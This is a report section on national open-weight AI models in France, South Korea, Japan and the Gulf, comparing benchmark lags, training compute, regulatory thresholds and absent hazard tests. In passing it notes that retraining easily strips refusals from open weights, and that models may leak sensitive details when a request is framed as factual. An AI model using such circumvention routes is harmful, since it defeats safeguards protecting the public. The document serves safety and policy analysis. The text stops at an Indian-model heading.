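FrontierCode 2.0 is a private test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's change, and its results depend heavily on the setup. Mistral reports 19.7 percent for Large 4, just ahead of 19.3 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis, which used different software to run the test, measured 28 percent for DeepSeek's October version at its highest effort setting and 46 percent for Opus 5.5. Large 4's narrow lead therefore disappears when it is compared with the newer DeepSeek version at that setting.

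Another coding test, DeepSWE, has the same problem. Mistral's chart put Large 4 at 62 percent and GLM-5.3 at 61. Franzen found that the comparison changes on the test's live leaderboard, which uses the best published configuration.

Large 4 led the downloadable models on Terminal-Bench for six days, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. K3.1 Pro had already scored 67 percent when Artificial Analysis launched version 5.0 of its index. The two models' scores come from different indexes, which may run the test differently, but that probably can't explain a 26-point gap. The closed model Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent, according to Nolan.

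People who judge code by eye also place Large 4 between the leading open and closed models. In blind comparisons that Mistral ran with the data company Surge, graders preferred Large 4's answers to GLM-5.3's on 64 percent of prompts and to Claude Opus 5.5's on 22 percent.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

Large 4 is subject to the EU's AI Act, which regulates general-purpose models partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Above 10^23 operations, a developer must meet transparency rules and comply with copyright law. Above 10^25, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also make sure it is safe and secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk.

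Mistral hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Large 4, but the hardware allows a rough estimate. The company used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for about two months, or 5.2 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training.

3,800 × 5.2 million × 2.5 × 10^15 ≈ 4.9 × 10^25

No training run gets close to the maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Large runs often achieve 30 to 40 percent of it, which would put Mistral Large 4 at 1.5 to 2 × 10^25 operations. Mistral would have stayed under the threshold only if its run achieved less than about 20 percent.

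The model's size gives a second estimate of its training compute. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so Large 4, with 49 billion active parameters, would reach 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens. That is a lot of text, but within the range of recent large models, and reinforcement learning adds to the total. Large 4 is probably above 10^25 operations, but close enough that a calculation from the developer's exact records could put it below.

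The AI Act relieves developers of some transparency duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence, but not if the model has systemic risk, as the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Large 4 may not qualify anyway. Its licence lets people download, modify and use the model commercially, but a company that wants to offer it as a service must buy a separate licence from Mistral. Maier therefore calls it open-weight rather than open source in the strict sense.

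The law is vague about what keeping a model safe involves, so the European Commission had experts draw up a voluntary code. Regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the law, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral as a signatory. Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026.

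The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires a developer to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, keep the model below that level, and record its work in two documents. The Framework sets out the developer's general method and risk levels, much like the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Model Report applies them to a particular model. The developer must assess the model before release and keep monitoring it afterwards, but monitoring is difficult once copies are on other people's machines.

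*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the final text of that chapter, requires every signatory to assess four risks, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method conclusively rules out the risk. Safeguards must also withstand attacks such as malicious retraining, given how the developer releases the model. Read strictly, that is a demanding standard for open weights. Retraining removes refusals so easily that a developer relying on them alone would struggle to meet the standard for a model with dangerous abilities.

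### Mistral's thresholds

Mistral appears to have published no framework with capability thresholds and no result that places Large 4 above or below one. It isn't among the twelve companies whose published safety policies METR compared. Its announcements of Large 4 include benchmark scores and refusal rates, but no level of hacking or biological ability at which the company would have withheld the weights.

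Mistral may still have thresholds. Under the code, companies send their Framework and Model Reports to the Commission's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. If training Large 4 took more than 10^25 operations and Mistral is keeping its commitments, the AI Office should have a document that compares the model with Mistral's own risk levels. But nobody outside Mistral and the AI Office can check whether those levels are strict or whether the tests included a retrained copy.

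Mistral was secretive about its models before Large 4. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, which covers the company's disclosures up to December 2025, gave it zero for explaining how it acquired its training data. Mistral said, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Mistral used the most robust defence so far for an open model, which is to leave hazardous material out of the training data.

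Mistral would probably have had trouble ruling out a High rating for Large 4 under OpenAI's precautionary standard for hacking, though the comparison is rough. That rating would have been hard to rule out for GLM-5.2, and Large 4 is about level with GLM-5.2's successor in coding and does well at reproducing software flaws. There is no sign that Large 4 is near the Critical level.

The argument that Large 4 has reached the biology threshold rests only on its general ability. Anthropic first activated its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and Large 4 is almost certainly stronger than Opus 4 overall. But a model trained mainly to write code and handle office work could be weak at laboratory biology, and Mistral's announcements contain little evidence either way.

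Orange Cyberdefense, a large French security company, plans to test Large 4 in depth, according to LeMagIT. To measure how far the model is from OpenAI's thresholds, Orange would have to retrain a copy to stop refusing harmful requests, then run it on tests of building cyberattacks and on simulated networks. Any results will come after the weights are public, unlike those from the British and American tests of Kimi K3.

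## South Korea and Japan: a state competition and its models

South Korea has more say over its open models than France has over Mistral's, because its state competition, the Independent AI Foundation Model project, requires the teams to publish what they build. By August 2026 the four remaining teams had done so, and the best model was about six months behind the leading closed models on a general index. None of the four seems to have published a test of how much its model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

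### How the competition works

*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the competition's rules. The five teams, chosen from fifteen consortia, were Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and shared them among the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts. Kan and colleagues put the whole budget at about $350 million, more than twice the figure The Korea Times gave in 2025.

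Benchmarks count for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. The AA Index supplies 25 of the benchmark points and a confidential test by the National Information Society Agency the other 15, Kim (2026) reported in the Edaily article *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*.

NC AI came last in the first round. The government also disqualified Naver for using image and audio encoders (separate networks that convert pictures and sound for the language model) from Alibaba's Qwen family. Teams may copy a foreign design, but they must train every component themselves. After Naver left, no remaining team was on METR's list of companies with published safety policies. Motif Technologies, a start-up spun out of a software company in February 2025, won a supplementary contest for the vacant place.

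### The August 2026 scores

Motif's open model was ten points ahead of Upstage's open competition entry, Solar Open 2, which scored 37. Some reports give a gap of five points because they compare Motif with Upstage's other new model, Solar Pro 4, which scored 42. Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026) describes that model as proprietary.

All the Korean scores in the table are from version 4.1.1 of the AA Index. The parameter counts come from the developers and from Artificial Analysis' *Solar Open2 250B*.

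| Model | Developer | Parameters (active per token) | Score | Approximate lag in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 314 billion (13.2 billion) | 47 | 6 months |
| Solar Pro 4 (closed) | Upstage | Not listed | 42 | 9 months |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 250 billion (15 billion) | 37 | 12 months |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion (33 billion) | 35 | 13 months |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 billion (37 billion) | 31 | 16 months |

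The evidence for K-EXAONE 2.0's lag is the most direct. Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 4 vs. o3* gives OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, an estimated 31 on the same version of the index. That puts LG's model 16 months behind, or more if an earlier closed model would also have scored 31.

The closest match for Motif 3 is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Gemini 46 in June, but on the older version 4.1. Scores seem to have risen slightly with the revision, since Kimi K3 went from 57.1 to 60 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE*). Gemini would therefore probably score 47 or a bit more on the newer version, which supports a lag of about six months. Even without Gemini, the lag was at least 112 days, because GPT-5.5 came out on April 23 and scored 55 in the June ranking.

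The three lags in the middle of the table are rougher because they were estimated by assuming that the best closed score rose in a straight line from o3's 31 to Gemini's 46 over ten months. Solar Open 2's 37 is two-fifths of the way up that line, which corresponds to August 2025. The true lag could be several months longer or shorter, but it should be between 6 and 16 months.

*A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?*, an automatically translated article from Korea's Money Today, gives the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 63, which is almost certainly wrong. The newer Opus 4.8 scored only 56 in June, when the highest score of any model was 60. The 63 probably belongs to a later model whose name was garbled.

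Motif 3 ranked fourth among open-weight models when Artificial Analysis published the scores on August 13. It was 13 points behind the open leader, Kimi K3, which put it close to the second tier of Chinese models rather than the top. Four days later, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 with less than a tenth of Motif 3's parameters, according to Willison's *9 posts tagged "artificial-analysis"* (2026).

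Building larger models didn't help the larger Korean companies much. LG built K-EXAONE 2.0 by enlarging its previous 236-billion-parameter model and training it further. The new model scored 31 on the AA Index, up from 22, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell from 83.8 to 83.5 percent, according to LG AI Research's *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*.

### What Motif 3 cost

Motif has fewer than 30 employees and had raised $17 million. Its first model trained from scratch, released in June 2025, had only 2.6 billion parameters. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million at September 2026 prices. Motif 3 outscored the best American open models of the time, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling, which scored 42. Inkling's developer, Thinking Machines, had raised $2 billion in its first funding round.

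The estimate looks plausible given what Motif has published about the training run. Its technical report, *Motif 3* (2026), gives about 12.5 trillion training tokens. With the usual rule of six operations per active parameter for each token, the main run took:

6 × 13.2 billion × 12.5 trillion ≈ 9.9 × 10^23 operations

That is between a fifteenth and a twentieth of the estimate for Mistral Large 4. Motif had access to 768 Nvidia B200 chips. If each ran at 35 percent of its peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, the run took about 17 days. At an assumed rent of $5 per chip per hour, it cost about $1.6 million. At half that efficiency, it would have cost just over $3 million.

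Most of the $15 million must therefore have gone to other things, such as trial runs and post-training. Motif trained six specialist versions of the model by reinforcement learning and a seventh, for software engineering, on worked examples. The final model then learned from all seven. At $5 per chip-hour, $15 million would rent all 768 chips for a little over five months. That is about what one would expect from a small company working at full capacity between two rounds of a competition.

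The $15 million doesn't include salaries, data, or the research from other laboratories that Motif could read for free. The model's attention mechanism, which determines what earlier text to take into account, builds on one from DeepSeek and uses another component from Qwen. Motif also made its own changes, and in experiments with models of about 10 billion parameters, its version reached the same training result as DeepSeek's with 9.2 percent fewer tokens. But a team without published Chinese designs to start from would have needed many more experiments, so what Motif spent to follow closely behind the leaders is of little use for estimating the cost of leading.

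Kan and colleagues conclude that a near-frontier open model is "obviously well within budget for every major nation state". They are right about computing costs, and this matters for how many states could one day publish a dangerous model. Skilled people may be harder to find. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage all had more established AI teams than Motif but scored lower.

### Why the highest scorer lost

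On August 18 the government eliminated Motif and kept the other three. Motif had the best benchmark score but came last with both the experts and the users.

Kan and colleagues call this "baffling", and some of their criticisms are hard to answer. The users knew which company's model they were testing, which probably favoured LG and SK Telecom. The ten experts graded matters such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", on which a company with 30 employees can hardly compete with a conglomerate. Some reviewers reportedly worried that foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad, though the competition's rules require every team to publish its technology. *Top AAII Motif Eliminated* (Kim, 2026) links the outcome to the government's growing interest in much larger models, which suited LG.

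There is also a case for the government's decision. Motif led the other teams in six of the nine tests in the AA Index, but developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and the index accounted for a quarter of the total marks. If users found the model worse in everyday work, the ministry was right to take that seriously. Nobody ran blind user tests, which would have settled whether they did.

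SK Telecom's A.X K2 shows how fragile such scores are. It scored 35 in August, but Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2* later listed it at 9, probably on version 5 of the index. The median for comparable models on that page was 23, so A.X K2's score seems to have fallen more than most. Motif 3's score on version 5 would be a much better guide to whether its score of 47 reflected general ability.

The index also has no Korean-language test, which matters a lot for models that the state funded partly for their Korean. Upstage reports in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) that its model scored 86.8 on producing finished office documents in Korean, 1.8 points more than DeepSeek V4 Flash. The previous Solar Open scored 3.4. But a Korean model isn't necessarily the best at Korean. On LG's own chart, DeepSeek V4 Pro beats K-EXAONE 2.0 on all four Korean tests, including a test of professional knowledge,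 where it scored 80.5 percent to K-EXAONE's 69.1.

### Safety tests that measure refusals

LG AI Research reports that K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 99.8 on KGC-Safety and 89.5 on ROK-Fortress, two safety benchmarks. On ROK-Fortress, its predecessor scored 60.9 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 47.6. LG AI Research presents the average of its model's two benchmark scores as evidence that the model is safer than the leading Chinese ones.

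*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), the paper that describes the benchmark, shows that it has little to do with dangerous ability. Each of the 1,235 tasks pairs a prompt designed to draw out harmful content with a similar but innocent one, and graders use a checklist to decide how harmful the answer is. The tasks come in English and Korean, with American and Korean settings, to show whether a model's caution depends on the language or the country. One of the four subject areas covers leaks of sensitive military or infrastructure information, because a model may refuse to explain how to do something but reveal the same details when the request looks like a factual question.

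The score is useful for a chat service, but it measures whether a model gives harmful advice rather than how capable the model is. LG published the weights under an Apache 2.0 licence, so users can remove the refusals. LG's model card includes no tests of biological, chemical or hacking ability.

The other three teams' documents follow much the same pattern. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company made its safety training data. A stronger model wrote reasoned answers to harmful and borderline requests in English and Korean, following one of 50 sets of rules, and a check then removed dangerous details and needless refusals. Upstage tested whether Solar Open 2 recognises requests that are harmful under Korean norms. Motif groups its evaluations into agentic work, reasoning, knowledge, instruction-following and long documents, with no category for hazards.

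The competition gave the teams little reason to test for dangerous abilities, since none of its four scored parts covers them. South Korea has had a government AI Safety Institute since November 2024, but it doesn't appear to have published results from biological, chemical or hacking tests of any of the four models. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, which shows that governments can run such tests.

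Without those tests, the models' distance from the published thresholds can only be inferred from their general ability. Motif 3 is the most likely to be near a hacking threshold. It scored about as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro on the AA Index, and the security company Irregular rated Gemini's hacking ability in the same range as GLM-5.2's. Under the precautionary standard that OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, Motif might well have been unable to rule out a High rating. But a model can do well on the AA Index and still be poor at hacking, so this is little more than a reason to run the test.

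K-EXAONE 2.0 is probably further from that line. It scored 43.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, a skill that hacking also requires. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 64 percent.

Even the weakest of the four Korean models is uncomfortably close to the level that prompted the first precautionary ratings in biology. All four score at least as high overall as OpenAI's o3, which was released one month before Anthropic activated its safeguards and three months before OpenAI activated its own. However, a similar overall score doesn't show similar knowledge of biology.

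An attacker could run Motif 3 more cheaply than the other large models. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3 NVFP4* is a compressed version that stores each weight in about four bits. It takes up roughly 160 gigabytes, which fits on a few data-centre chips, while LG's instructions for K-EXAONE 2.0 use sixteen chips. Few people seem to have run LG's model. Its page showed 3,334 downloads in a month, less than 1 percent of the figure for GLM-5.3.

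### The AI Basic Act and the planned data centres

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

These duties almost certainly don't apply to any of the four models. Motif 3's main training run used about a hundredth of the threshold of 10^26 operations. A.X K2, with 33 billion active parameters and 8.5 trillion training tokens, used about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, a sixtieth of the threshold. LG would have had to train K-EXAONE 2.0 on about 450 trillion tokens, 36 times as many as Motif used, to reach it. Post-training adds to these totals but wouldn't close gaps of this size. The models probably also fall below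 the EU's lower threshold.

A threshold this high spares small companies a lot of work. But Motif 3 roughly matched a closed model from six months earlier with a hundredth of the threshold's computation, and training gets more efficient every year. A Korean model could become dangerously capable well before its training used enough computation for the law to require a check.

The opposite could also happen, because South Korea plans to build far more computing capacity. In July 2026 it announced a $919 billion plan for 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. SK Group is to build 5 gigawatts of the first phase, GS Group 2.4 and Naver 1. Motif's 768 chips draw less than 2 megawatts, and at 35 percent of their peak speed they would need almost five years to perform 10^26 operations. A one-gigawatt site of the same chips could do it in about three and a half days.

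Kan and colleagues expect the companies to sell much of this capacity to customers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so the plan gives the government the option of building a Korean frontier model but doesn't guarantee one. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet in August that the elimination format couldn't continue and that the state would put more chips and data into top-tier models in 2027, according to Kim (2026), in *AAII*. If one of those models crosses 10^26 operations, its developer will have to do the risk assessment that the first four could skip.

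### Japan's unmeasured models

Japan also pays for open models, but there is very little independent evidence about how good they are. Since 2024 its economy ministry has subsidised computing for model developers through its GENIAC programme. One of the largest resulting models is LLM-jp-3 172B, which the National Institute of Informatics, a public research institute, released in December 2024 along with its training data.

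The institute reported that its own model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model was probably still weaker than GPT-4, which would put it at least 21 months behind when it came out. It is now two years old, and later subsidised models may be much better, but none seems to have a published score on the AA Index or the Epoch Capabilities Index, so their lag is unknown.

Artificial Analysis found that South Korea's Motif 3 and Solar Pro 4 had the highest scores of any models from outside the United States and China. Any Japanese model it had tested by August 2026 must therefore have scored no more than 42, which puts it at least six months behind the closed frontier.

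LLM-jp-3 172B was probably far below any danger threshold. GPT-3.5 came out more than two years before the first models for which Anthropic and OpenAI activated their biological safeguards, and closed models improved greatly in between. Nobody has published the score needed to make even this rough comparison for the newer Japanese models.

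## The Gulf: Falcon, K2 and ALLaM

In September 2023, Abu Dhabi's state-owned Technology Innovation Institute (TII) published Falcon 180B, then one of the strongest models that anyone could download. TII has since turned to small models far behind the frontier. The Gulf's most capable open model in 2026 is K2 Horizon, from the state-backed Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi. It probably trailed the best closed models by four to nine months at release.

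### From Falcon 180B to K2 Horizon

At its release, Falcon 180B ranked sixth among the 23 open and closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI's *Falcon-180B*. Its score of 107 was three points below that of Stable Beluga 2, an open model that Stability AI had adapted from Meta's Llama 2. By 2026, Falcon 180B had dropped to 213th of 248.

| Model and release date | Builder | Parameters | Licence | Score | Lag at release |
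|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, September 2023 | TII | 180 billion | Modified Apache 2.0 | 107 on the ECI | About 4 months, very roughly |
| Jais 2, December 2025 | Inception, Cerebras and MBZUAI | 70 billion | Open weights | No known score on the ECI or AA Index | Unknown |
| Falcon H1R 7B, January 2026 | TII | 7 billion | Falcon LLM licence | 16 on version 4.0 of the AA Index | More than 10 months |
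| K2 Think V2, January 2026 | MBZUAI | 70 billion | Apache 2.0 | 11 on the AA Index in October 2026 (estimate) | Probably at least 5 months |
| K2 Horizon 375B, September 2026 | MBZUAI | 375 billion (23 billion active) | Apache 2.0 | 31 on the AA Index in October 2026 | 4 to 9 months |
| K2 Horizon 32B, September 2026 | MBZUAI | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | No known total score | Unknown |

The first lag is a rough estimate. LLM Reference's *Falcon 180B* describes the model's results as similar to those of Google's PaLM 2 Large, a closed model from May 2023.

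The bound for Falcon H1R is firmer. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 35 on the same version of the AA Index. Falcon H1R scored less than half that almost a year later.

K2 Think V2 performed about as well as equivalent open models from Nvidia, OpenAI and Alibaba in an Artificial Analysis assessment that MBZUAI paid for, according to the Financial Times' *UAE launches ‘sovereign’ open AI model to counter Chinese rivals*. If the OpenAI model was gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, K2 Think V2 was at least five months behind the frontier, because OpenAI's best closed models were already stronger then.

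K2 Horizon would probably have scored between 42 and 53 on the AA Index. This range comes from ten tests that MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) reports in *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*. The model beat the American model Inkling on eight of them and lost to Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on nine. In August, Inkling scored 42 on the index and GLM-5.2 scored 53. Willison (2026) notes in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that GLM-5.2 scored one point more than Alibaba's much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B.

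OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released more than four months before K2 Horizon, scored 55 on the index in June. That score is close enough for this purpose because the index's August revision moved most scores by less than a point (Artificial Analysis, 2026). At the other end of the range, the straight-line estimate used for the Korean models puts the first closed model to score 42 in November 2025, about nine months before K2 Horizon.

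Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index on September 4, the day after K2 Horizon's release. The new version had harder tasks and more private questions, and it dropped GPQA Diamond, which no longer distinguished between the best models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gave the model a score of 31, well above the median of 18 for large open models. If this score came from version 4.3.2, K2 Horizon was 7 points behind the preview of Mistral Large 4. Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2* gives the older model an estimated 11, probably on the same version, so MBZUAI seems to have made a lot of progress in under a year.

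The 32-billion-parameter K2 Horizon is much weaker than the flagship. It scored 1.4 percent on research-level physics problems, according to IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B FP8*, while the flagship scored 8.6 percent. *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* reports IFM's own results for an unfinished version of the 32B model, which scored 36.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 79.8 percent for Qwen 3.8 27B.

### Models built on foreign weights

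MBZUAI launched the first K2 Think in September 2025 with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. The university said the 32-billion-parameter model performed about as well as much larger models on mathematics and science (The National, *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system to rival OpenAI*, 2025). Researchers at ETH Zurich criticised MBZUAI for exaggerating the model's abilities.

K2 Think is based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, according to Dataconomy's *MBZUAI unveils K2 Think reasoning model based on Qwen 2.5* (2025). An earlier version of Jais, the UAE's Arabic model, started from Meta's Llama-2-70B, according to the OSAI Index. Anyone could already get the base models' abilities by downloading them, so these releases probably added little danger.

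MBZUAI then trained its own 70-billion-parameter base model, K2-V2, and published it in December 2025 with its data, training details and intermediate checkpoints, according to MBZUAI's *K2-V2* (2025). K2 Think V2 is built on it. MBZUAI also checked the training data for benchmark questions, which answered some of the ETH Zurich group's criticism. Jasper Dekoninck, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told the Financial Times that being the best fully open model was a less significant milestone because so few other models are equally transparent.

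TII and MBZUAI trained the models in the table themselves, and Jais 2's builders did the same. The results for these models, unlike those for the first K2 Think, reflect what the developers can do without a foreign base model.

### Arabic and efficiency

TII switched to smaller models soon after Falcon 180B. Its next model, Falcon 2 11B, has a sixteenth of the parameters. It scores 109 in Epoch AI's *Falcon 2-11B*, about the same as Falcon 180B, although Epoch AI may have calculated the two scores at different times.

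The Falcon H1 models combine the transformer, the usual design for language models, with Mamba, a design that needs less memory for long texts. The Arabic versions came out in January 2026 with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *TII’s Latest Falcon-H1 Tops the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard*. TII says the largest model beat Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard.

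Falcon H1R 7B, the reasoning version, is very good at mathematics for its size. It scored 88.1 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American school contest, according to TII's *Introducing Falcon H1R 7B*. But it scored only 5 percent on Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests whether a model can finish difficult command-line tasks, while GPT-5.5 scored 61 percent in April 2026. TII points out that version 4.0 of the AA Index gives more weight to such tasks and less to mathematics, which favours a different kind of model. That's a fair defence of Falcon as a product, but command-line work is much closer to hacking than contest mathematics is.

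The Jais 2 models prioritize Arabic. G42's subsidiary Inception, the American chipmaker Cerebras and MBZUAI trained 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions from scratch on far less text than developers of similar models used, according to *Jais 2* (2025). Cerebras argues that global models often misread Arabic dialects, politeness and religious questions, and that earlier Arabic models were too small to hold broad knowledge.

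Saudi Arabia's ALLaM has a similar purpose. Its 7-billion-parameter preview can be downloaded, but the weights of the larger version that runs the Saudi company Humain's chat service don't seem to be public. According to Wizwand's *Arabic Language Evaluation on AraLing-Bench*, in March 2026 the second 7B preview scored 74.7 percent on a 150-question test of Arabic grammar, spelling and comprehension, and Jais 2, which is ten times larger, scored 77.3 percent, a difference of four questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.7 percent.

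A small model can be excellent at Arabic, which is much of what the Gulf governments are paying for. But Arabic scores don't measure how far a model is behind the frontier, and ALLaM has no known score on the AA Index or the ECI.

### Ambition, computing or staff

The Gulf is rich and plans enormous data centres, so it may seem odd that its models trail those of a Korean start-up's size class or a private company in Paris. A shortage of computing explains less of this than one might expect. Falcon 180B learned from 3.5 trillion tokens, and it uses all its parameters for each one. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token, training took:

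6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations

That is almost four times the main training run of South Korea's Motif 3, which roughly matched a closed model from February 2026. TII had enough computing power for a run the size of Motif 3's three years earlier, in 2023, but it lacked the better training methods that Motif could copy.

MBZUAI trained K2 Think V2 on fewer than 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to the Financial Times. At full speed, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^18 operations a second. That is nearly the same speed as Motif's 768 newer chips and about a fifth of the speed of the chips Mistral used for Large 4.

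The UAE and the United States plan to build a campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*. That is more than a thousand times the roughly 3 megawatts that two thousand H200s need. But Abu Dhabi plans a huge cluster for Stargate, the data-centre project led by OpenAI, so much of the new capacity may serve American companies. The country's total capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much its own model developers will get.

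There is little evidence that a staff shortage is holding MBZUAI back. IFM dates only from May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris (MBZUAI, 2026). The foreign offices suggest that it has to recruit some of its researchers abroad, but it went from adapting a Chinese model to training a 375-billion-parameter one in a year. Motif also managed with a small team.

Limited ambition best explains Falcon's lag. In a TII statement, chief executive Najwa Aaraj presents Falcon H1R as a compact model that keeps memory and energy use low. The UAE wants "a seat at the table" more than first place, according to a Fortune report quoted in Datamation's *UAE AI Model K2 Think Rivals ChatGPT in Global Race*.

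That fits MBZUAI less well. Its president, Eric Xing, wants to offer a Western answer to Chinese open models, and the university built K2 Horizon's flagship to compete with them. MBZUAI more likely lags because it started late and has a small share of the country's chips. Abu Dhabi could increase that share quickly. If the government gave IFM even a small part of the new campus, the lag of Abu Dhabi's best model could shrink within a year or two.

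### The ranking that puts Falcon first

Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, ranked Falcon H1 first in the world in its Sovereign AI LLM Index for the first half of 2026. The index covers more than 80 countries and 170 models and uses four criteria, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*:

| Criterion | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Ownership | The government leads or owns the project |
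| Foundational build | The developer trained the model from scratch |
| Language | The model covers local languages and dialects in depth |
| Deployment | Many people use it, for example through a public service |

Falcon H1 led on all four. Abu Dhabi's government owns the model's developer and uses Falcon H1 in TAMM, the emirate's app for public services. ALLaM, Jais 2 and K2 Think V2 also ranked ahead of models from France, South Korea, Japan and India.

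None of the ranking's criteria measures how well a model reasons, writes code or finds software flaws. In April 2026, which the ranking covers, the ten highest-scoring open models on the AA Index were all Chinese, led by Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro with 54 points each. Falcon H1R had scored 16 on the same version of the index. Mistral can't get full marks for ownership, however good its models are, because private investors own most of it. South Korea and Japan also rely mainly on private companies with government support, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index* explains.

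The ranking measures national control reasonably well, although that control is incomplete. The Financial Times reports that MBZUAI relied on American cloud computing services for K2 Think V2, so a foreign supplier could have interrupted the work. For safety, ownership matters mainly because it shows who could stop a release. Abu Dhabi could do that far more easily than France could.

### G42's thresholds and the missing tests

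Of the three Abu Dhabi developers, only G42 is on METR's list of companies with frontier safety policies. The list had the same twelve companies in March 2025, when METR (2025) compared them, and in the December update.

G42 wrote its Frontier AI Safety Framework with SaferAI and METR. The framework's "Frontier Capability Thresholds" cover help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and autonomous behaviour. A governance board that includes G42's general counsel and its head of technology risk oversees compliance. In its announcement, G42 also promised yearly external reviews and a public transparency report.

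G42's framework should apply to Jais 2, since Inception belongs to G42, and perhaps to K2 Think V2, which G42 announced jointly with MBZUAI. G42 doesn't seem to have published results showing whether either model exceeds its thresholds. K2 Horizon, the Gulf model most in need of such an assessment, may fall outside the framework because MBZUAI presented it as the work of its own institute.

IFM's model card for K2 Horizon reports no tests of biological or hacking ability. TII included safety examples in Falcon H1R's training but reports no hazard tests either. Neither developer appears to have published a policy stating when it would withhold a model's weights.

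Falcon H1R is probably well below the first biological thresholds. It scored less than half as high as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released three months before it first activated its precautionary safeguards. That gap is somewhat reassuring even without a biology test.

K2 Horizon is much less reassuring. It is almost certainly stronger overall than OpenAI's o3, which came out a month before Anthropic activated those safeguards. K2 Horizon also scored 70.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while LG lists 64 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's narrow hacking tasks. The case for a High hacking rating is weaker than for GLM-5.2, which beat K2 Horizon on most tests, but it is strong enough that IFM should have tested a copy with the refusals removed.

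If MBZUAI publishes all of K2 Horizon's training data, outside researchers can search it for hazardous material, a check that Mistral doesn't offer. The launch announcement said every model came with its data and code, but the flagship's model card said these "will be released".

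## India: Sarvam 105B

Sarvam 105B was about two years behind the best closed models when the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI published its weights in March 2026. That lag was longer than that of the best models from South Korea, France and the UAE that spring, so Sarvam 105B is a good test of whether a model so far behind is also far from the danger thresholds.

### Discounted chips

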